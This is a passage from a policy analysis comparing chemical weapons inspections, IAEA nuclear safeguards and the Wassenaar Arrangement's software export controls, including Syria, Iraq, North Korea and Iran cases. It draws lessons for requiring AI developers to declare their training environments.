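Governments seldom explain requests that they did not make, so the reasons are largely a matter of inference.

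Political risk may not be the main reason governments don't request inspections. A request is a formal accusation before the Council, and it could do lasting harm to relations with the host. Yet governments have made similar accusations without asking for an inspection. Britain blamed Russia for the Salisbury attack in 2018, and in 2019 the United States said that Myanmar had failed to declare a weapons programme from the 1980s. Both governments had already risked that harm by making the accusation.

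Fear of finding nothing explains these cases better. A small nerve agent programme might fit into a few rooms, the host has up to five days to clear them, and the inspectors then have 84 hours to inspect. A clean report would not prove the host innocent, but the host would certainly present it that way. The accuser would also have to supply the information behind its suspicion and might expose an intelligence source in doing so. The same concern had helped keep the Novichoks out of the treaty negotiations.

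Retaliation is harder to assess because no state has yet demanded an inspection. A state that did might soon receive a demand to open one of its own military laboratories. The American exemptions suggest, though, that Congress took the prospect of unwelcome inspections seriously.

Members can also use gentler procedures than a challenge inspection. Under Article IX, a state that receives a request for clarification must answer within 10 days. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can have the Director-General set up a group of experts, and after 60 days without a resolution the requesting state can ask for a special session of all members. In October 2021, 45 members used the 10-day procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny. Russia replied with questions of its own, the dispute remained open, and none of the 45 requested a challenge inspection. In this case at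 least, the gentler procedures did not work, so they seem to have displaced challenge inspections mainly because they are easier to use.

A state can also invite the OPCW in, as Britain did after the Salisbury attack. Such a visit can help identify a chemical at the scene of an attack, but it does not give inspectors access to the place where the chemical was made.

### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared a stockpile and 27 production facilities. The OPCW and the United Nations ran a joint mission there from October 2013 to September 2014, which Trapp (2015) reviewed for the OPCW in *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*. The declared chemicals left the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 facilities.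 Judged only on the correctness of Syria's declaration, this was a considerable success.

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to resolve the gaps and contradictions in Syria's declaration. Syria kept revising the declaration, and the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) counts 20 amendments by October 2024. The May 2026 edition of the OPCW's monthly report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, lists 26 issues the team had raised since 2014, of which seven had been resolved. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

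Diplomatic pressure achieved little while Bashar al-Assad's government was in power. In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three chemical attacks in March 2017, declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote and to hold office in the organisation (OPCW, 2025), but its declaration remained incomplete.

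After Assad fell in December 2024, the new Syrian government offered to help, and OPCW teams began visiting sites in March 2025. By November, according to a count attributed to that month's OPCW report, they had visited 19 locations, 15 of them suspected sites that Syria had never declared. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information pointing to more than 100 others.

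Inspections in Syria were slow even though the government was willing to host them. In August 2025 inspectors took samples from decaying buried barrels. In January 2026 the OPCW shared results showing a chemical warfare agent, but it did not report a second agent, found in further samples, until May. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. The OPCW withdrew its staff in March 2026 because of the regional war and did not send a new team to search undeclared sites until early May.

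That team made the largest find so far, discovering dozens of munitions at several undeclared locations, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), a report by the Syrian state news agency, says the bombs were the type used in the 2017 attacks on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets the type used in Ghouta.

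Syria amended its declaration in June to add a production facility, two storage facilities, some empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to a briefing in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, which the American representative at the same meeting described as empty. This was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014.

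The search has continued since then. In November 2026, the OPCW's Director-General told members that a team had found, early that month, what appeared to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

The OPCW's staff had said since 2014 that they could not confirm Syria's declaration, and the May discoveries showed that the missing weapons existed. This makes it hard to accept Russia's claim to the Security Council in September that the staff had politicised the issue and dragged it out for more than ten years. For a decade, though, the staff could show only that the declaration was inconsistent. The missing weapons were found only with the help of a new government. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that by June 2026 this government had facilitated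 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

Even now, Syria may be unable to make a complete declaration. Its ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told *Arms Control Today* that he did not expect a "100-percent accurate declaration". The OPCW's members seem to have accepted this. The 2021 decision required Syria to complete every measure the Council had demanded before regaining its rights, but in November 2025 the members let the Council take "any progress made" into account instead. The OPCW's May 2026 report still recorded none of the measures as complete, and in July the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. It would have been odd to keep punishing a cooperative government for its predecessor's lies, but the Council rewarded that cooperation without waiting for a complete declaration.

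### Whether an unused power still deters

Challenge inspections may deter cheating because a government planning a secret weapons programme has to assume that inspectors could arrive at any site on 12 hours' notice. That may lead it to choose smaller and more expensive facilities, or to drop the plan. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, describes challenge inspections as a complement to routine ones, but they can serve as one only if cheats believe that someone might request an inspection. If deterrence works, nobody needs to make a request, so the absence of requests does not prove that deterrence has failed.

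Syria is evidence against the idea that the right to demand an inspection deters states from hiding chemical weapons. Assad's government kept undeclared weapons even though every other member had that right, and it used sarin in 2017. But a government fighting for survival in a civil war may be unusually hard to deter, so the case does not settle how the right affects more stable states.

Syria also makes some explanations for the disuse of challenge inspections look weaker. By 2018 many governments had publicly accused Assad's government of chemical attacks, so another accusation would have done them little harm. Most of them also had little to fear from a retaliatory request by Syria. Russia could not have vetoed an inspection, because the Council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote. Yet no government requested one, probably mainly because a substitute was available. Under the Council's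 2013 decision, inspectors already had to visit any other site that a member identified as part of the Syrian programme, unless the Director-General thought a visit unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter.

On balance, the challenge inspection is no longer a working tool, though states still have the legal right to request one and a single determined government could revive it. Each suspected violation that passes without a request makes the next request look more drastic, and potential violators can see this too.

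The power to request inspections under Article IX has gone unused in large part because using it requires one government to accuse another. A national regulator of training environments could visit undeclared developers without an accusation, either at random or on a tip from an employee, and often enough that finding nothing would not embarrass anyone. If an international agreement copied Article IX, its inspection power would probably go unused too.

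## How nuclear safeguards came to look beyond declared facilities

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It can ask to see a suspicious site on its own initiative, whereas a challenge inspection for chemical weapons requires one government to accuse another first. Until the early 1990s, the IAEA in practice inspected only sites that states had declared, and Iraq hid a weapons programme from it. The reforms that followed include a duty to declare research that involves no nuclear material, which is probably the closest nuclear precedent for declaring training environments.

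### What a state declares

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. A state that signs one declares its nuclear facilities, their design, and the stocks and flows of nuclear material in them.

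Facilities include reactors, separate storage sites, and plants that enrich uranium, make fuel or reprocess it. Any other place that customarily uses more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material is also a facility. This unit weights material by how dangerous it is. A kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. For enriched uranium, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, so 100 kg enriched to 4 percent counts as 0.16 and 100 kg enriched to 60 percent counts as 36.

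The state describes each facility's purpose, capacity, location and layout, how material moves through it, and how the operator measures that material. If a drawing is especially sensitive, inspectors can study it on the state's premises instead of receiving a copy. A state can also ask for a separate accounting boundary around a commercially sensitive process step, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out. Both arrangements would suit an AI laboratory willing to show its training environments but not to hand them over.

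The state sends an initial report of all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It then reports additions and removals within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur, and the results of each physical stocktaking within 30 days.

The small-quantity exemption is harder to exploit than the chemical thresholds. A state can have up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium exempted, with less enriched uranium counting for less toward the limit. The limit covers the whole country, so a state can't exempt more by splitting material between sites. The model agreement similarly adds up successive small shipments between the same two states over three months. A regulator could do the same by counting training environments across all of a developer's subsidiaries.

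During routine inspections, inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points" within a facility and examine its records. They give 24 hours' notice for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice for most others, though they may make some visits unannounced. The basic ceiling for a reactor is 50 inspector-days a year.

### Weighing what is missing

The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material with which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20 percent or more). These figures allow for losses during manufacture, so they are larger than the smallest amounts that can explode. The uranium figure counts only the uranium-235, so about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent makes one significant quantity.

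Inspectors look for missing material with a simple formula:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium. It receives 1,000 kg, ships 950 kg, and measures 347 kg at the end of the year. It should have 350 kg, so 3 kg is unaccounted for.

That may mean nothing, because every measurement has some error. The glossary gives an expected error of 0.5 percent (one standard deviation) for balancing the material accounts at a plutonium fuel plant. For the 1,000 kg the plant handled, that is 5 kg. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a plant that had diverted nothing would still show a gap of 3 kg or more, in either direction, in about 55 percent of years.

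Now suppose someone removes 8 kg. An alarm set to go off falsely in only 5 percent of years would go off only at a gap of about 8.2 kg or more, so it would miss this theft slightly more than half the time. For the alarm to catch a theft 95 percent of the time, someone would have to take about 16.5 kg, or about two significant quantities.

Large reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, are even harder to check. The expected measurement error is 1 percent, so a plant that separates 8,000 kg a year has an error of 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity. More frequent stocktaking helps against a sudden theft, but less against small monthly thefts. The IAEA therefore also uses seals and cameras. At most reactors it can count whole fuel assemblies, so the gap between the count and the records should be zero.

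The formula works only because plutonium is conserved. If a kilogram leaves one plant, that plant has a kilogram less and another place has a kilogram more. But a laboratory can send a training environment to a subsidiary and keep a copy. An inspector could compare the two lists of files, but even if they matched, other copies could exist elsewhere. Computing time behaves more like plutonium, since a chip cannot run two full workloads at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes accounting for its use.

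### What Iraq hid

Iraq's declarations passed inspection under this system. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors went about twice a year to Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, where they checked the declared reactors and found their highly enriched fuel in place. In other buildings on the site, which the inspectors did not visit, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium.

Iraq's main enrichment method used large electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had used it to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and then largely abandoned it as inefficient, so few people were looking for it. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was installing separators at an undeclared plant at Tarmiya and building a second plant at Ash Sharqat.

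The ceasefire terms gave inspectors much wider powers than a safeguards agreement does. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying the magnet equipment away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme in July. Iraq had just lost a war, so the episode is weak evidence that ordinary inspectors would have found the same things, even with better rules.

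After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the fuel that inspectors had been checking and make a bomb before the next inspection. The war interrupted the work. The IAEA estimates in its glossary that turning unused highly enriched fuel into metal weapon parts takes one to three weeks, and that used fuel takes one to three months. Inspections every six months were too infrequent to catch such a conversion in time.

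The main failure was in checking that states' declarations were complete, and the legal text only partly explains it. The 1972 model agreement already gave the IAEA the right and duty to apply safeguards to *all* nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, including any the state had not declared. But the detailed rules on access dealt mostly with declared places, and governments and the IAEA had come to treat safeguards as covering only those places.

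### Special inspections in Romania and North Korea

The model agreement gave the IAEA one way to go further, the special inspection. The IAEA can seek one if it considers a state's information inadequate, and the inspection may include places that routine inspections don't cover. The IAEA must first consult the state and obtain its agreement. If they disagree, the dispute can go to the Board of Governors, a group of member states that oversees the IAEA, and the Board can demand urgent action. In February 1992 the Board confirmed that special inspections could cover undeclared locations.

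Romania provided an easy test later that year. Its communist government had fallen in 1989, and the new government had little reason to protect the old one's secrets, as was also the case in Syria three decades later. It invited the IAEA to examine what the old government had done. Inspectors established that a research institute had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. The Board reported the breach to the UN Security Council for information only, and nobody punished Romania.

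North Korea was a much harder case. Its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant and dated the plutonium by measuring americium, which builds up at a known rate after purification as plutonium-241 decays. The results pointed to several operations over about three years. American satellite photographs also showed two apparent waste stores that North Korea had not declared, where samples might have revealed how much plutonium it had made.

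The IAEA requested a special inspection of the two sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board found North Korea in breach on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council, which urged compliance but imposed no penalty. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze the known plutonium programme and postponed the disputed inspections, which never took place. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

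North Korea refused a special inspection even though the IAEA, an international body, had requested it and had laboratory evidence to support the request. This weakens the argument that challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention failed mainly because one government must accuse another. The IAEA is not known to have pressed an unwilling state to accept a special inspection since. A national regulator is in a stronger position because a company cannot withdraw from the country's laws, although it may be able to move its work abroad.

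One advantage of the nuclear rules is that the IAEA's Board can report a state that refuses to cooperate to the Security Council without proof of diversion. It can do so if the agency is "not able to verify" that nothing has been diverted. A rule for AI developers could also treat an unverifiable declaration as a violation, but it would need to distinguish developers that obstruct inspectors from those that merely keep poor records.

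### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA started a reform programme to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. North Korea was one of the cases that showed the need to look for undeclared activities, according to an IAEA account of the reforms. By 1995, according to an IAEA report to its members, the agency had divided the proposals into those it could adopt under existing agreements and those that required new legal authority from each state. That authority came in the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which the Board approved in May 1997.

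States choose whether to accept the protocol, and more than 140 have brought one into force. They must then declare a good deal that their safeguards agreement leaves out:

- research on the nuclear fuel cycle that does not involve nuclear material
- every building on a nuclear site, and what it is for
- the manufacture of certain equipment, such as the spinning tubes inside centrifuges
- exports of listed equipment and materials, every quarter
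- uranium mines and ore-processing plants
- approved plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years, as the Congressional Research Service (2017), which advises the US Congress, notes.

The manufacturing and export entries cover the supply chain, so a state that wants to hide an enrichment plant must also hide where its centrifuges came from. The IAEA can compare one state's declared exports with another's declared plants. Vendors' sales records could provide a similar check on the training environments that a laboratory buys.

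The protocol also allows more visits, which the IAEA calls complementary access and makes regularly. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* gives the notice periods as at least 24 hours for a location outside the declared sites and at least two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances, for certain visits at declared facilities. These visits carry much less stigma than a special inspection, which may be why states tolerate them.

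The right to visit "any location" is limited. At a place the state has not declared, inspectors must begin with environmental sampling. They may look around and use radiation detectors there only if the samples leave the question unresolved, and any other method needs the state's agreement. A state that cannot grant access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at a neighbouring location or by other means. Managed access also applies.

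Environmental sampling means wiping surfaces with a cloth and analysing the dust. Working with uranium releases microscopic particles that are very hard to clean up, and their isotopes show how enriched the material is. The glossary describes one instrument that can analyse as little as a trillionth of a gram.

In Iran, this technique exposed a false or incomplete account, but it took years to establish which parts were false. In 2003 Iran delayed sampling at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran where it had tested centrifuges, and renovated the building in the meantime. Inspectors still found particles of highly enriched uranium, although Iran said it had enriched uranium only slightly. Further investigation largely supported Iran's explanation that most of these particles had arrived on second-hand equipment from abroad.

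If a state accepts the protocol and the IAEA finds no indication of diversion or undeclared activity, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The state may then receive fewer routine inspections at some facilities, which gives governments a reason to declare more. But the conclusion depends on an absence of warning signs and cannot prove that nothing is hidden.

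### Declaring research that leaves nothing to weigh

The research declaration exists because engineers can develop some weapons-relevant technology extensively without nuclear material. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) gives centrifuges as an example. Material accounting cannot cover work on a centrifuge until uranium enters the machine.

A state must describe research it funds, authorises, controls or commissions on seven parts of the nuclear fuel cycle, including enrichment, reactors and reprocessing, even if the work takes place in another country. The protocol excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research" and work on medicine, farming, health effects and improved maintenance.

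The first version of the guidelines, in 1997, mostly repeated the protocol's wording on this point, and states found that wording hard to apply. Under the 2004 version, a state should declare research that would, if it succeeded, have a direct application related at least in part to developing one of the seven listed processes.

A laboratory that measures reaction rates to design a process for recovering plutonium from used fuel should appear in the declaration, but a laboratory doing similar chemistry to recover a medical isotope need not. This test of purpose also covers computer simulations and feasibility studies, so a state may have to declare software because of what it is meant to help build.

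Some distinctions remain awkward. A state should declare research on preventing a reactor accident but not research on how radiation affects health after one. A device that checks whether reactor pipes are still sound counts as maintenance and is exempt. The guidelines acknowledge that states will have to use judgement and recommend that they consult the IAEA.

Each entry describes a project as a whole rather than every experiment or file. It gives the title, project number and address, the state's connection with the work, the objective and progress so far, any foreign partners, and the intended use if that is not obvious. The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol taking effect, and updates are due by 15 May each year. A project that ends during the year appears in one final update.

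The guidelines include specimen entries for an imaginary country, Ruritania. One describes a privately funded study at a government laboratory of whether lasers developed for other isotopes could enrich uranium. Another describes a university's program for simulating how fuel burns up in a reactor. In the following year's update, the university reports that it lacks good enough data on several isotopes, so it has started a side study and extended the main project. A third entry describes a nuclear waste project that has so far involved only reading the literature and defining its aims.

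This format would work much better under constant revision than a list of individual training environments. A developer could declare a project to train a model to run an accounts department for a whole working day, and the entry would stay accurate however many thousands of environments the project produced. The two questions also fit fairly well, because they separate similar pieces of work by purpose.

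Such an entry is hard to check. The protocol bars the IAEA from verifying these declarations mechanically or systematically, and the agency may visit a research location only to resolve a question or inconsistency. It can compare an entry with scientific publications, equipment purchases and other declarations. These comparisons will often reveal a large engineering project but may miss a few people running simulations. An accurate summary can also omit the most important detail.

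Private research is another weak point. If the state has no role in the research, it must declare only work on enrichment, reprocessing and some waste treatment, and it need only make "every reasonable effort" to supply the information. This was a tolerable compromise because nuclear research depends heavily on governments. The same compromise would leave a serious gap in a rule for AI, since private companies train most of the leading models.

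### When a new plant must be declared

The 1972 model left the deadline for declaring a new facility to separate technical arrangements with each state. Under the original version of Code 3.1 of these arrangements, a state normally had to supply design information no later than 180 days before nuclear material first entered the facility. A state could therefore spend years building an enrichment plant in secret without missing the deadline.

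The Board changed this in 1992. Under modified Code 3.1, a state must provide preliminary information as soon as it decides to build a facility or authorises its construction, then add detail as design and construction proceed. States had to accept the change individually, and Iran was slow to do so.

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed a large nuclear site under construction at Natanz. It turned out to be an enrichment plant designed for about 50,000 centrifuges. Iran was still under the original Code 3.1, and no uranium had entered the plant, so it could argue that the declaration was not yet due. Iran had broken its agreement in other ways, for example by failing to report uranium it imported in 1991 and centrifuge tests that used uranium. Iran accepted the modified code in February 2003.

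Four years later, Iran announced that it had suspended the modified code and gone back to the 180-day rule, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA replied that a state could not do this alone. The model text supports the IAEA's position, because it provides for changes to the technical arrangements "by agreement between the Agency and the State".

The dispute became much more serious in September 2009, when Iran told the IAEA about a second enrichment plant, under construction inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Four days later, the United States, Britain and France announced that they already knew about it. Iran said it had chosen the site in the second half of 2007, after suspending the modified code, and was declaring the plant well over 180 days before any uranium would arrive. The IAEA considered the declaration late even if Iran's date was correct, and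 it had information suggesting that design work had begun in 2006, when even Iran accepted that the modified code applied.

Iran agreed under the 2015 nuclear deal to apply the modified code again, but in February 2021 it stopped applying both the code and the Additional Protocol. On 12 June 2025, after the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, Iran announced another enrichment plant. Israel attacked Iran the next day, before inspectors could visit the plant.

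An early declaration deadline is useful for nuclear plants because construction takes years and satellites can photograph it. A duty to declare agentic training could likewise begin when a developer decides on a training run, which would cover environments that do not exist yet. But outsiders can observe little of a decision made inside a company, and the developer could easily dispute when it was made.

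### Iran in late 2026

Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since May 1974 (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency*, 1974). But since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors have had no access to those sites. According to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), nuclear facilities were hit again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

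The main concern is Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, close to the level used in weapons. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) states that the IAEA's September 2026 report still used an estimate of 440.9 kg, dated 13 June 2025, and could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location. At 60 percent, that amount would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA has an opening stock for its material balance but has been unable to measure the closing stock for almost 18 months.

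In June 2026 the Board demanded access and an account of the uranium, but did not refer Iran to the Security Council (Associated Press, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026). Little had changed by November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning to the other sites.

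Iran says that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats, but that it has a "firm commitment" to resume safeguards when conditions allow (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the disruption confuses the victim with the aggressor (Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that Tehran has also tied the inspectors' return to a wider agreement, which suggests that safety is not its only concern.

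Iran is right that the attacks interrupted the inspections, but the model agreement does not let a state keep inspectors out until there is a political settlement. If unusual circumstances require extra limits on access, the state and the IAEA must promptly make arrangements that let the IAEA do its job. The state must also submit a special report without delay if material may have been lost.

If inspectors return to Iran, they can weigh any uranium they find and compare it with the June 2025 estimate. They could detect a large shortfall even if Iran had destroyed every record. Inspectors returning to an AI laboratory after 18 months could not check training environments this way, because the laboratory could hand over every file on its last declaration and still have kept, copied or used any number of others.

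## How the Wassenaar Arrangement lists software, and the dispute over intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods and control exports of them under their own laws. It has no inspectors, but its members have worked since 1996 on describing programs precisely enough for an exporter to know which ones need a licence. They got one description badly wrong in 2013, when they tried to restrict the sale of spyware and also restricted a good deal of ordinary security work.

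### A list without inspectors

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names the United States, Russia, India, Japan and every EU country except Cyprus among its members, but not China or Israel. The group replaced COCOM, the committee through which Western governments restricted trade with the Soviet bloc. Members must run export controls comparable to COCOM's, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the American non-proliferation organisation NTI.

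The lists change once a year. According to Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*, officials argue over the technical text in working groups, a plenary meeting usually adopts the changes in December, and each state then writes them into its own law. The plenary decides by consensus, so any member can block a change.

A World Trade Organization account describes the Wassenaar Arrangement's decisions as politically binding and says that governments implement them at their own discretion. Each government decides whether to license a sale. Members tell one another about some of the licences they refuse, but one state's refusal does not bind the others.

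Unlike the chemical and nuclear regimes, the Arrangement covers transfers, not possession. A company can write listed software and use it in its own country for years without reporting it. An AI laboratory that built its training environments and trained its models in one country would have nothing to report under such a rule. The Arrangement is therefore a useful precedent for how to describe software, but a weak one for requiring developers to declare it.

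### How a software entry works

The dual-use list has nine categories, such as electronics and computers, each divided into equipment, test and production equipment, materials, software and technology. "Technology" means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Entry 4.D.4, for example, is the fourth software entry in the computer category.

Many software entries in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) depend on an equipment entry. Entry 4.D.1, for example, covers software specially designed or modified to develop or produce listed computers. Other entries describe what a program does. Entry 3.D.6 covers software for designing chips with a particular advanced transistor structure, if it is specially designed to turn a description of the circuit's logic into a layout file or to optimise power or timing.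 The entry names no product, so a company cannot avoid it by renaming or rewriting the program.

Numerical thresholds need more updating. The October 2021 US regulations covered software for developing computers faster than 15 weighted teraflops, a measure of calculating speed. The Arrangement's December 2022 list set that threshold at 24.

The phrase "specially designed" greatly narrows what these entries cover. A missile engineer may use an ordinary compiler, the program that turns written code into something a machine can run, but an entry for missile software doesn't cover it because nobody designed it specially for missiles. Without some such limit, the entry would cover many ordinary programming tools.

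The Wassenaar Arrangement has never defined "specially designed." The term appears in its lists without the quotation marks that signal a defined term, so it takes its dictionary meaning. The United States has its own definition, which covers items with properties "peculiarly responsible" for a controlled function but exempts several kinds of them. Two members can therefore apply the same entry to the same program and reach different answers. In 2015, Anderson warned in *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, an analysis for the digital-rights group Access, that interpretations might vary among states.

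If an entry for training environments relied on the term "specially designed", it would probably cover little beyond the tasks and the grader. That may be an advantage, because those two parts reveal the most about what the developer wants the model to learn.

### What the General Software Note exempts

A General Software Note at the front of the list exempts three kinds of software from control. The first is mass-market software, which is sold from stock without restriction in shops or online and which users can install without substantial help from the supplier. This exemption does not cover encryption, which has its own rules. The second is software in the public domain, which here means software that anyone who has it may pass on freely, even if it is copyrighted. The third is the minimum machine-readable code needed to install, run or repair an item that already has an export licence.

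Members also agreed that their laws should cover listed software however it is transferred, including electronically. This closed a gap in the controls, but governments find it much harder to stop a download than a physical shipment at a port.

The note would exempt most training environments on public hubs, but not an accounting simulation that a vendor builds for one laboratory under an exclusive contract. This division seems sensible because the custom environments are probably more informative, but it would stop making sense if free environments became as useful as private ones.

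### The entry of 2013

In 2011 and 2012, activists and researchers found evidence that European companies had offered or sold spyware to governments in the Middle East that used such tools against dissidents. The Arrangement's member states responded in December 2013 by adding entries on "intrusion software" and on equipment for monitoring internet traffic.

A program counts as intrusion software if it meets two conditions. First, it must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed-off part of the machine. Second, it must either extract or alter data, or change the normal running of another program so that it executes instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software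 and programs that owners install to track their equipment.

The entry did not control the intrusion software itself. It controlled the systems around it, as the parts of a typical spyware product show.

| Part of the product | Listed in 2013? |
|---|---|
| Exploit, the code that uses a flaw to break into a phone | No |
| Implant, the program that then runs on the phone and copies messages | No |
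| Software that builds implants to order | Yes |
| Server and console from which an operator sends and runs implants | Yes |
| Information needed to develop or use that server and console | Yes |
| Information needed to develop exploits and implants | Yes |

The drafters had a good practical reason to leave out the first two. If these had been listed, a traveller who carried an infected phone across a border would have exported a controlled item, and so would an antivirus company that sent a virus sample to a colleague abroad. The drafters instead listed the tools that sellers use to make intrusion software, which left out the copies on victims' devices. A regulator could copy this approach by listing the system that generates training environments, such as the designer model in *SPADE*, instead of each environment it generates.

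Most of the dispute concerned the last row of the table. An explanation of how to break into a program is much the same whether it is written for an attacker or for the engineer who has to fix the flaw. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) point out in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that the entry implicitly involved software flaws and exploits, which no regime had previously regulated.

### Why security researchers objected

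The exemption for published material favoured publishing a software flaw over reporting it privately, although publishing was more dangerous. Suppose a researcher in Texas found a flaw in a German company's program. To prove that the flaw was serious, the researcher wrote an exploit that defeated one of the program's protections, and explained how it worked. Publishing the exploit and explanation would have made them public-domain material and freed them from control. Sending them privately to the company, so that it could fix the flaw before criminals learned of it, would have been an export of controlled technology and might have needed a licence.

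Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, had a similar problem. Their tools build exploits, deliver them and control the machines they compromise, as a spyware console does. The main difference is that the network's owner has agreed to the attack, but the 2013 entry did not mention consent. The entry could also have hindered teams that respond to attacks in progress, because they share technical details across borders within hours and cannot wait weeks for a licence.

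The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, confirmed two of these readings in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), its proposal to adopt the entry. According to the proposal, the entry included penetration-testing products, and the controlled technology included proprietary research on vulnerabilities.

The proposal would have required a licence for every destination except Canada and removed nearly all the standing exceptions that exporters normally use, including the one for mass-market software. By default, officials would have refused licences for anything that had or supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or "zero-day" capabilities, which exploit flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. Applicants would have had to hand over the relevant source code on request. The bureau also asked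 how many licences companies would need for "deemed exports", which occur when someone in the United States shares controlled technology with a foreign national, such as a colleague.

The Bureau of Industry and Security received almost 300 comments on its proposal. Its later *Information Security Controls* (2021) grouped the objections under three headings: the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate, the licensing burden on legitimate business was heavy, and the technology control could cripple research. Many of the critics sold security products and had an interest in lighter rules. But the bureau concluded that the comments had revealed serious problems, and it went back to renegotiate the Wassenaar text instead of trying to fix its proposal.

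The EU had applied the same entry since the end of 2014 without comparable opposition, which suggests that the strictness of the American version was part of the problem. It was not the only problem, since Hewlett-Packard pulled out of sponsoring a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo in 2015, citing the legal difficulty of handling the contestants' exploits under the Wassenaar rules.

### The repair

American negotiators went back to the Arrangement in 2016 and 2017, and in December 2017 the members published three changes.

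The original wording covered tools for the "operation" of intrusion software or "communication with" it. The new wording refers to "command and control", which describes a spyware console better than a defensive product that only exchanges data with malicious code.

A second change exempts software that only provides updates, if the owner or administrator of the receiving system authorises them and the updated software is not intrusion software or a tool for running it.

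The most important change exempts technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Both terms are defined by who is involved and why. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so that it gets fixed. A researcher in Texas can now report a flaw to a German company without a licence, but cannot use the exemption to sell the same information to a spyware maker. Under a further note, national authorities may still check that people who use the exemption qualify for it.

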